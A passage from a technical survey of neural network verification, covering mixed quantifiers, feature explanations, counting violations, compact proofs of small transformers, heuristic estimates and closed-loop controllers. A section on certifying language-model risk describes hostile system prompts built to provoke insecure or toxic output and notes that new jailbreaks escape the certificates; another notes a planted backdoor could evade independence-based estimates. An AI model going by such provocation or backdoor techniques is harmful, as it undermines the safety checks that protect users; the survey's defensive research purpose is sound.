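| Particle classifier (CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
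| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method succeeded only on the bar exam network. On the others it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples.

"Global" still means "everywhere in a box", and the boxes differ greatly in size. For ACAS Xu, the box covers about 0.02% of the operating range and contains the distant, slow intruders from the property that took Katz and colleagues four and a half days. For activity recognition, where a network infers from body sensors whether somebody is walking or standing, the box is the full range of all 561 inputs. One proof then covers every input the network can receive, which no collection of boxes around data points could do. However, an ε of 0.001 is only 0.05% of each input's range, and TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property at ε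 = 0.01 with κ = 0.6.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) takes a different approach to the same kind of property. It uses networks whose inputs are strings of bits, so both quantifiers range over finite sets.

### "For every y there is an x"

The formulas above contain two quantifiers, but both are "for all". Their negation contains two "there is" quantifiers, and one search can look for x and x′ together. A claim that mixes the two kinds does not reduce to a single search. An example is the claim that g can produce every output from 0 to 1:

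∀y ∈ [0, 1], ∃x ∈ [−1, 1], g(x) = y

A counterexample would be a value y that g never outputs. Confirming such a y requires a proof that no x produces it, so running the network once is not enough. There are also infinitely many candidates for y.

This limit appears in Vehicle, a language for writing specifications at a higher level than verifier queries. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used it to prove that, for all sensor readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, the output of a steering network with over 20,000 nodes stays within 1.25 of y − 2x. The Vehicle compiler turned this claim into two lists of inequalities for Marabou.

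An older edition of Vehicle's *Quantifiers* page gives "for every y there is an x with f(x) = y" as its example of a forbidden property. A property may not use both "for all" and "there is" over infinite sets, even if the engineer moves one of them into a separate function, but the two may appear in separate properties. *Vehicle* (2024) explains that Marabou accepts only linear constraints with "there is" quantifiers, so the compiler reports an error for anything else. The July 2026 edition of the *Quantifiers* page no longer has the example but still lists verification over infinite sets as "partially supported".

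Sometimes an engineer can remove the inner quantifier by hand. For g, the input x = y − ½ always works, so it is enough to prove

∀y ∈ [0, 1], g(y − ½) = y

which has only one quantifier. If y ranges over a short list, such as 0, ½ and 1, the claim becomes three separate searches for x.

Verifying ReLU networks can remain decidable when properties mix quantifiers. Bollig bases a specification language for networks on linear real arithmetic, the logic of addition and order on the real numbers, in which formulas can mix quantifiers freely. Bollig proves the language decidable using automata that read the digits of numbers as infinite strings. The δ-decidability algorithm of Gao and colleagues also accepts mixed quantifiers if all of them are bounded. Verifiers restrict mixing because their speed depends on looking for one counterexample at a time.

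### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of the query language VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output, so it cannot directly express monotonicity. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes that engineers got around this by merging several networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that solvers then cannot share bounds between copies of a network, and that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product.

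In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare several networks. To check that a network N is monotonic, an engineer would declare N, declare a second network as equal to it, and write the conditions on both sets of inputs. The solver can then reuse what it deduces about one copy for the other. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, for example to check that retraining has not changed the outputs much.

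Version 2.0 also lets an engineer write conditions on the values of hidden neurons. Every input and output now needs a number type, such as 32-bit floating point. To use a verifier that ignores rounding, the engineer has to choose the type "real", so the query records that the result may not hold for the deployed program.

The assertions still contain no quantifiers, so a query can express "for all x and x′" but not "for every y there is an x".

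### Which features fix a decision

Mixed quantifiers also arise in interpretability. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan and the applicant asks why. One precise answer is a set of features that guarantees the approval whatever the other features are. Researchers call this a formal or abductive explanation. For an input a, a set S of features is sufficient if

∀x ∈ D (if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then x gets the same label as a)

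Checking a given S is therefore a "for all" question that an ordinary verifier can handle, but finding the smallest S has the form "there is a set such that for all inputs".

Let the network have three features between 0 and 1, and let it approve when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. The applicant's features are (1, 1, 1). To test a set, hold its features at 1 and set the others to 0, which gives the lowest possible score:

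| Features held at 1 | Lowest score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| x₂ only | 1 | no |
| x₃ only | 1 | no |
| x₁ only | 2 | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | yes |

The three remaining sets each contain x₁ and are also sufficient. Both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are minimal, meaning that neither stays sufficient if it loses a feature, but {x₁} is the smallest.

A simple procedure finds a minimal set by starting with all features held and releasing each one in turn if the set stays sufficient without it. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, it releases only x₁ and ends with {x₂, x₃}. In the reverse order, it ends with {x₁}. Both orders take three queries, one per feature. Finding the smallest set with certainty may require testing a large share of all the sets, of which there are 8 here and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 by 28 picture. Even a correct guess can't be confirmed quickly, because showing that a set is sufficient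 already takes a proof.

Even one query per feature takes a lot of computation, because each query is an NP-complete verification problem, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out. That paper merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range encloses the original's. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the fact that the queries differ only in which features they hold fixed. Fixing more features shrinks the input region, so a combination of ReLU states that is impossible for one set of fixed features remains impossible for any larger set containing it, and the verifier need not rule it out again.

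*FAME* (2026) uses computed bounds instead of exact answers. It produced explanations for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 pictures, where exact methods are too slow. When the bounds are too loose to show that a feature is unnecessary, the method keeps that feature. The resulting set of features is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and *FAME* includes a procedure for measuring the worst-case excess.

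An explanation also depends on D. If the applicant's features could fall only to 0.8 instead of 0, the lowest score with no features held fixed would be 3.2, and the empty set would explain the approval. For images, the pixels outside the set can take any values in D, including static, so a sufficient set may need many pixels that matter little in real photographs.

### Counting violations

For some purposes, knowing the share of the region where a property fails is more useful than knowing only that it fails somewhere. For N and the 0.1 claim on the box from 0 to 10, that share is 3.8%.

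An exact count has to account for the whole region, while a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, cite a proof that the counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as the true/false assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does. It can be much harder, as with formulas in which no clause contains "not". Making every variable true satisfies such a formula, but nobody knows a fast way to count all the assignments that do.

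Branch and bound can still enclose the share of inputs that violate a claim between two proved limits. For example, if y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the claim y ≤ 0.7 fails on 30% of the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose the verifier cuts this interval into eight equal pieces. Bounds on y show that the claim holds throughout the four inner pieces and fails throughout the two outermost, leaving two pieces open. The share of violations is between 25% and 50%. Halving the open pieces narrows this range to between 25% and 37.5%, and the verifier can continue until the range is narrow enough.

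Boetius and colleagues apply this method to any suitable probability distribution over a box, not only the uniform one. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, their verifier took 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample points to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and divide the region accordingly. The samples only guide the division, so the resulting range is still guaranteed.

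Such bounds can be used to verify fairness. Boetius and colleagues stress that a network that never receives an applicant's gender automatically satisfies the two-input version of fairness, even if other features reveal gender. Demographic parity instead compares approval rates, and often requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 0.8 times the other group's. If a verifier proves that the rates lie between 26% and 28% for the disadvantaged group and between 30% and 32% for the other, the ratio is at least 26/32, or about 0.81, and the requirement holds. This proof depends on the assumed distribution of applicants.

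Sampling is a much cheaper way to estimate a share. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to set its sample sizes, gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence:

ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,521

The number of runs required doesn't depend on the size of the network or how many inputs it has. Unlike a proved range, however, the estimate may be off by more than 5 percentage points in about one such experiment in a thousand, and nothing in the result shows which one. If all 1,521 runs satisfy the property, then with 99.9% confidence, violations make up less than about 0.45% of the region. More runs would lower that bound, but never to zero.

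Some methods combine sampling with linear bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the ranges of hidden neurons from samples and then applies ordinary linear bounds. The sampled ranges are narrower than proved ones, and the method resolves some competition instances that leading verifiers leave unresolved. Its answers hold only at a stated confidence level, because an unsampled input may push a neuron outside its estimated range.

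## Finite sets of token sequences and proofs from a model's mechanism

A proof about a box of embeddings leaves open which sentences the box contains. For a language model, an engineer can avoid this problem by quantifying over the text itself. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let Sₙ be the set of all sequences of at most n tokens. Then the claim

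∀s ∈ Sₙ, P(s)

ranges over a finite set, which it would not do without the length limit. Running the model on every sequence would settle it, provided that a program can check P.

With a vocabulary of 64 tokens there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of length 4, and a computer can run a small model on all of them. Including the shorter sequences adds only 266,304. Large language models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, so there are about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens, the length of a page or two. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences left, still too many to check one by one.

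A proof over a finite set of token sequences has to cover many sequences at once. One way is to find out how the model works and base the proof on that mechanism.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

Mechanistic interpretability tries to translate a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prove how accurate some very small transformers are. The models read K numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each model has one attention layer and no ReLUs. The team trained 151 such models from different random starting weights, and the models' average accuracy over all 16,777,216 inputs was 99.92%.

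What they prove about a model M is a statement about a share of the inputs:

(number of sequences s of length 4 for which M(s) is the largest number in s) / 64⁴ ≥ b

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem, proved by hand, that a certain program C gives a lower bound on accuracy, meaning that C(M′) is at most the accuracy of M′ for every model M′ of this architecture. The second is the record of running C on the trained model. This record is by far the longer part, so the amount of computation needed to run C serves as the length of the proof.

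In the brute-force proof, C runs the model on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

Shorter proofs depend on how the models work. At the last position, the attention layer gives every number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the numbers' contributions. The models are accurate because a number's score rises with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one, and because each number's contribution mostly raises the output for that number. For the input 49, 49, 50, 49, the single 50 gets about 53% of the weight, just enough to outweigh the three copies of 49.

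The next proof uses little of this. If the model prefers a wrong answer w on some sequence, the lead of w over the right answer is, up to a positive factor, a sum with one term per position. If position effects are negligible and the largest and last numbers are fixed, each term depends only on the number at that position. Leaving the last position unchanged, we can copy the smaller number with the largest term over the other smaller numbers. This cannot lower the sum, so the model still prefers w. A model that fails on 3, 5, 9, 7 must therefore also fail on 3, 3, 9, 7 or on 5, 5, 9, 7.

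So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one smaller number. There are 87,360 such combinations. The program uses the worst order for each, which covers the small position effects. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and establishes an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The models are also right on most of the remaining sequences, but this proof cannot establish that.

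### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

To get below cubic cost, a proof has to stop looking at all three numbers together. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants that do this, which with the other two makes 102 proof strategies. The averages over the 151 models for some of them are:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
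| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, attention scores simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Same, with a cheaper bound on the leftover scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives a rough count of the numbers that the program must read from the model one by one because the account of the mechanism does not supply them.

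The averaging trick shows how knowledge of the mechanism can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f + g, where f = 10y and g = −10y + z, with y either 0 or 1 and z either −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because the two minima use different values of y. Interval bounds on a network lose information in the same way. If one knows that g depends mainly on y, one can first average g over z, which gives −10y, and add that to f. The y terms cancel, the leftover part of g is at least −0.1, and the bound is exact. In the trained models, the trick raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

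The method is most useful when there are too many inputs to check by brute force. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, for K = 5, 10 and 20. With K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves that accuracy is at least 88.4% on average, while sampling gives an estimate of about 99.5%. For K = 5 and K = 10, with the original 64 numbers, the proved averages are 94.1% and 91.4%.

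### Noise in the weights

The bounds fall because the trained weights match the account only approximately. The 64 × 64 table of attention scores has one row for each possible last number and one column for each number that can receive attention. If the account were exact, each entry would depend only on its column. In the trained models, a single pattern of this kind has a singular value (a standard measure of how much of a table one simple pattern makes up) of about 7,800. The next strongest pattern has a singular value of about 13, and the rest looks like noise.

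This noise hardly affects the models, but it makes some of the proofs useless. The score table is a product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of the parts left out, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, too large to give a useful accuracy bound. For example, suppose 10,000 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually between −2 and 2, but a proof based only on the sizes of the errors has to allow for a total of 100.

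Ruling out the bad combinations requires showing that the errors do not line up. The obvious way is to multiply out the matrices, which is the work that the shorter proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer.

### Modular addition and permutations

The max-of-K models contain no ReLUs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, turned to small transformers with a ReLU layer that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Each of the layer's 512 neurons, they found, acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, so that the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

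∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Here c is a candidate answer and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder.

The proof bounds the error of this approximation by first splitting off the linear part of the ReLU, which needs no approximation. The slope of the remaining curve is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so a single error bound, calculated from the rectangles' positions and widths, covers all inputs. For the main model's four values of k, the proven bounds are between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to rectangles that overlap or leave gaps. The resulting errors partly cancel, but nobody knows how to calculate the cancellation without a lot of computation.

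This result quantifies over every a, b and c from 0 to 58. It establishes the accuracy of an approximation inside one layer, not the share of correct answers. The proof is meant to test the explanation, since all 3,481 pairs of inputs could easily have been checked by brute force.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which studies the same kind of task, proves that certain idealised networks almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons goes to infinity. The theorem by itself does not certify any trained network, because trained networks have finitely many neurons and imperfect weights.

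Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy bounds for trained networks with ReLUs. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. The program uses an explanation of the weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the real network's leads differ from the idealised ones by at most 3, then the right answer leads by at least 2 in the real network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one input pair gives its lead for all 14,400 pairs.

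The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force. Of the 100 networks, 45 had a proven accuracy of at least 95%, and about half had a proven accuracy of 0%. Under an older explanation, which groups the rearrangements into families called cosets, the proven accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks.

### Proofs about parts of a network

In these studies, people had to work out a proof by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values, at many layers at once, as combinations of a few active features. The proof compares the real values at each layer with the rewritten ones. If εₗ is the error limit at layer l, then

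εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an error and τₗ is the new error it adds. With ten layers that can each double an error and add 0.1, the final limit is 102.3, even if the actual errors stay small. On language models that write simple children's stories, the method gives useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

Another option is to prove that a small part of a network does the work of the whole. Such a part is known as a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the circuit, fixes all other components at constant values, and uses α,β-CROWN to prove

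∀z ∈ Z, ‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

where Z is a union of small regions around chosen pictures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with the usual practice of testing the circuit on sample inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, circuits chosen by sampling contained 16.5 filters on average and took a quarter of a second to find, but only 46.5% of them held up throughout their regions. The proven circuits contained 19.2 filters and took about 50 minutes each. For handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the sampled circuits held up. The proven circuits are therefore only slightly larger, though far slower to find, and so far the method has covered only image networks.

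### Does a short, tight proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues propose using the length and tightness of a proof to measure how well people understand a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) endorses this measure for assessing both the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

A proof much shorter than brute force may not have to draw on what the model has learned. The cubic proof is an example, or close to one. The step that reduces 16.8 million sequences to a few hundred thousand cases works for every one-layer attention-only transformer, trained or untrained. The only fact the proof needs about the learned weights is that positions matter little. Someone could run it without knowing that the scores rise with the size of the number and would still get a bound of 95.3%. α,β-CROWN also proves properties of infinitely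 many inputs without anybody understanding the network.

The argument also depends on a fair measure of proof length. In the table above, the proof with simplified attention scores uses more of the mechanism than the plain subcubic proof, yet it takes twice as many operations and its bound is lower. Its advantage would appear only in larger models. Gross and colleagues find that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, but this follows partly from the definitions, since both the number of unexplained dimensions and the proof length rise with the amount of brute-force checking. There is also no rule for weighing a bound of 95.3% at 2²⁵ operations against one of 70.2% at 2²¹.

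The premise that a wrong explanation cannot give a tight bound holds up much better. The program never assumes the explanation is true, so a false one gives a bound that is loose but still valid, because the idealised network is far from the real one. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds did depart from the explanation. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. The proofs revealed a difference that other tests can miss, since experiments that alter a network's internal values gave similar results whether or not the coset explanation could be true.

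Although a tight bound is good evidence for an explanation, a loose bound is only weak evidence against it. Gross and colleagues lean towards the view that a loose bound shows poor understanding, and treat difficulties in proving as difficulties in understanding. Wu and colleagues are more cautious, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and a clumsy choice can make the bound worthless. Noise is another reason for doubt, because if part of a network has no structure, even someone who knows everything about it may have no short proof.

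### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the max-of-K work, concluded from it that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in June 2024, argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those that play no role in its behaviour. Showing that something has no structure is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

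*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out ARC's alternative, which is to presume no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and to make a best guess on that basis. Suppose that a network misbehaves only when two neurons are active together, and that each is active on one input in a thousand. If nothing more is known, the strongest bound that can be proved is that misbehaviour occurs on at most one input in a thousand. Presuming that the neurons are independent gives an estimate of one in a million. If somebody then discovers that the second neuron is active whenever the first one is, the estimate rises to one in a thousand, whereas a proved bound never has to be raised.

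Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote such an estimate for the max-of-K model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy.

Proof length no longer measures the quality of these explanations, so ARC counts surprise in bits. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Since an OR gate gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), and the total falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. It takes 23 bits to describe and leaves no surprise. The count depends on what one considers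 possible beforehand, because specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND was the only alternative.

Sampling is a strong alternative to these estimates for measuring ordinary accuracy, so they would be most useful for failures too rare to turn up in a sample. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims for estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

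One objection is that a wrong presumption of independence does the most damage when failures are rare, since training or a planted backdoor can link the two neurons without anyone noticing. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation alongside the network during training. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general method accepts good arguments of this kind and rejects spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search for conditions such a method should meet.

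### Word substitutions

The earliest proofs about text models, from around 2019, mostly concerned small classifiers and the replacement of words by synonyms. The property is

∀s ∈ R(s₀), the classifier gives s the same label as s₀

where R(s₀) contains every sentence that results from swapping words of s₀ for alternatives on a fixed list. For a sentence of 20 words with five alternatives each, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, such sentences. A verifier can cover them all by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its alternatives in a box and proving the label for every combination of points. Every sentence in R(s₀) is then inside the region by construction. A rewording that changes the word order, or uses a word that isn't on the list, may be outside it.

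Nobody has yet used synonym sets to verify a whole large language model. Ladner and Althoff (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) apply them to single layers of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They ask whether a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's values with a few labelled features, stays close to those values when the wording changes. Their "for all" ranges over a region around the values that reworded sentences produced at that layer. Current verifiers cannot carry the synonym set through the earlier layers, so there is no proof that every rewording produces values in that region.

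Special training reduced the proven upper bound on the autoencoder's error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself may be the cause, because swapping a single word for a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. Robustness cannot be proved in those cases because the property is false.

Other researchers instead certify a model's behavior under small changes to the embeddings. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier work had described as detectors of repeated words. They tried to prove that each head keeps its strongest attention on the same token under every change of up to 0.0005 to each number in the embeddings. They succeeded for all 60 test prompts with one head, but for only one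 prompt with the other. This is a real difference between the heads, but each region tested contains only the original prompt. Even changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the results rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

### The probability of a bad response

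At each step of generating text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. Apart from rounding, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a claim such as "no response of up to 32 tokens contains an insult" is false for practically any model that samples from its whole vocabulary. It is more useful to ask how probable such responses are.

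Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute proven limits on this probability for one prompt at a time. Let Φ be a program that accepts or rejects a finished response. The quantity of interest is

P = sum of the probabilities of all responses that Φ accepts

BEAVER explores the possible responses as a tree. Suppose the first token is "No" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with probability 0.2, and something else with probability 0.1. After "No", the response ends with probability 0.9, and Φ accepts it, so the accepted probability so far is 0.63. After "Sure", one continuation has probability 0.5, and Φ rejects it, so the rejected probability so far is 0.1. The remaining 0.27 is undecided, so P lies between 0.63 and 0.90. These limits are valid whenever the program stops, and further steps can only tighten them.

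BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. BEAVER is a form of branch and bound that divides up probability instead of a box of inputs.

The experiments used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts per task. The prompts combine ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and responses stop after 32 tokens in the two tasks below. A prompt counts as safe if P is at least 90% and risky if P is lower. If the limits on P lie on both sides of 90%, the prompt is left undecided.

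| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Checking a prompt took about two minutes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁶⁰ responses of 32 tokens, but a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the model are often enough to check a prompt, because relatively few responses hold most of the probability. A comparison program that sampled responses at random and added up their exact probabilities certified far fewer toxic prompts as risky.

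The quantifier covers all responses up to the length limit, for one fixed prompt and one sampling method. A response counts as toxic if a particular classifier gives it a high score. The number of probable responses grows with length, so the method does not yet work for responses of several pages.

For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning, held each sample fixed, and bounded the probability of the answers that can follow it. In the coding task, the reasoning often contained a draft that passed the security check. The final answer was still provably risky after 22% of these drafts in one model and 49% in the other.

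### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Proofs for single prompts can support a statistical claim about many. Suppose 300 prompts are drawn independently from a probability distribution D, and BEAVER proves that 155 of them are risky, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B and insecure code. A standard formula for proportions then gives a lower limit of 46%, with 95% confidence, on the share of prompts in D that are risky for this model. For the other four models, the limit is at least 27%. In a third task, which tests whether models reveal leaked email addresses, the limit is at least 42% for all five.

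These figures certify danger, but the same formula can also certify safety. Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 of 300 toxicity prompts, so with 95% confidence it is safe on at least about 42% of the distribution those prompts were drawn from.

In such a certificate, the bounds on P for each sampled prompt are certain and cover all responses up to the length limit, but extending the result from the 300 prompts to the whole distribution is valid only at the stated confidence level. Wadhwa and colleagues list similar statistical certificates for bias, for risks in longer conversations and for an AI agent's choice of tools, but those sample the responses as well as the prompts.

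No certificate of this kind covers every prompt. In D, each base request appears with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts from a prepared collection. The certificate does not cover new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that are missing from that collection. Even within D, an attacker can choose prompts instead of drawing them at random. If 1% of the distribution is risky, an attacker who can find that 1% can use it every time.

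## Bounded numbers of steps and invariants

A network that steers a car runs many times a second. Each action changes the state of the car, and the network then reads the new state. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, and they call the machine and its surroundings the plant. Let F be the function that turns the state at one step into the state at the next, with both the network and the plant inside it. A typical safety claim is

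∀x₀ ∈ Init, ∀t ≤ T, xₜ is safe, where xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

As before, Init is the set of starting states and T is the last step covered. (A language model that writes text token by token also runs in a loop.)

A loop with two ReLUs shows how much depends on T:

xₜ₊₁ = ReLU(1.1xₜ) − ReLU(−1.1xₜ)

Suppose that x₀ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and that a state is safe if |x| ≤ 1. The right-hand side is 1.1xₜ, so the largest possible |x| after t steps is 0.5 × 1.1ᵗ, which is 0.974 at step 7 and 1.072 at step 8. The claim is therefore true for T = 7 and false for T = 8, so a proof for seven steps does not establish safety at the eighth. Shrinking the starting set only postpones the failure. If x₀ lies between −0.001 and 0.001, the state stays safe for 72 steps and can leave the safe region at step 73.

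### Unrolling

To prove such a claim, a verifier can write out T copies of F, each taking its input from the one before. This step, called unrolling, turns a statement about a loop into one about a larger network without loops. The verifier then looks for a counterexample, which is a list of states x₀, x₁, …, x_T that starts in Init, follows F at every step, and contains an unsafe state. Chip designers have used this search since the late 1990s under the name bounded model checking. If the search finds a counterexample, the engineer can replay the failure. If none exists, the system is safe up to step T. For the loop above with T = 8, the search could return the run that starts at x₀ = 0.5.

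The unrolled network has two ReLUs per step, so there are 4ᵀ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or 65,536 for T = 8. Only two need checking here, because the sign of x₀ decides the state of every later ReLU. Most loops can't be reduced this way. One standard test problem has a 100-neuron cruise control network that acts 50 times in five seconds. Unrolling it gives 5,000 neurons, plus 50 copies of the equations for the two cars.

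Physical systems can also switch abruptly between modes, as a ball does when it hits the ground. For such systems, Gao and colleagues (2014) limit both the number of switches and the time spent in each mode. A limit on total time alone would not limit the number of switches, because an idealised ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at every bounce bounces infinitely many times in a finite time. Their answer "safe" covers only behaviour within both limits. Even within these limits, the exact question is undecidable for some simple systems, and the algorithm always stops only because it allows an error margin δ.

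### How errors build up from step to step

Tools for closed loops usually work one step at a time instead of unrolling all the steps at once. They compute a set that contains every possible state after one step, use it as the starting set for the next, and continue to step T. Any looseness in one set carries over into all later ones.

Suppose that the plant adds the network's output u to the state:

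xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u(xₜ), where u(x) = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x)

Since u(x) = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. But if x is between −1 and 1, interval bounds only show that u is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because they ignore the fact that the network's output always opposes the current state. After ten steps, the interval bounds are ±57.7, while the true state is within ±0.001. Linear bounds avoid this error because they capture the halving exactly.

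Error can also come from the shape a tool uses to store the set. Let F turn the plane by 45 degrees, and let the starting set be the square with corners (±1, ±1). After one turn, the corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2, so the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. Eight turns return every point to its start, but a tool that stores the set as an upright box after each turn ends with a box 16 times too wide. Some tools reduce this error by using more flexible representations, such as tilted shapes with many sides or Taylor models, which are polynomials with a small interval added to cover the remaining error.

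### The ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying systems that move continuously, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all with a time limit. In most of them, the network reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. The plant keeps moving during that time, so "for all t" ranges over every moment and not only those at which the network acts. A selection of the 2026 results:

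| Benchmark | Time covered | Network runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 6 s | 30 | four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
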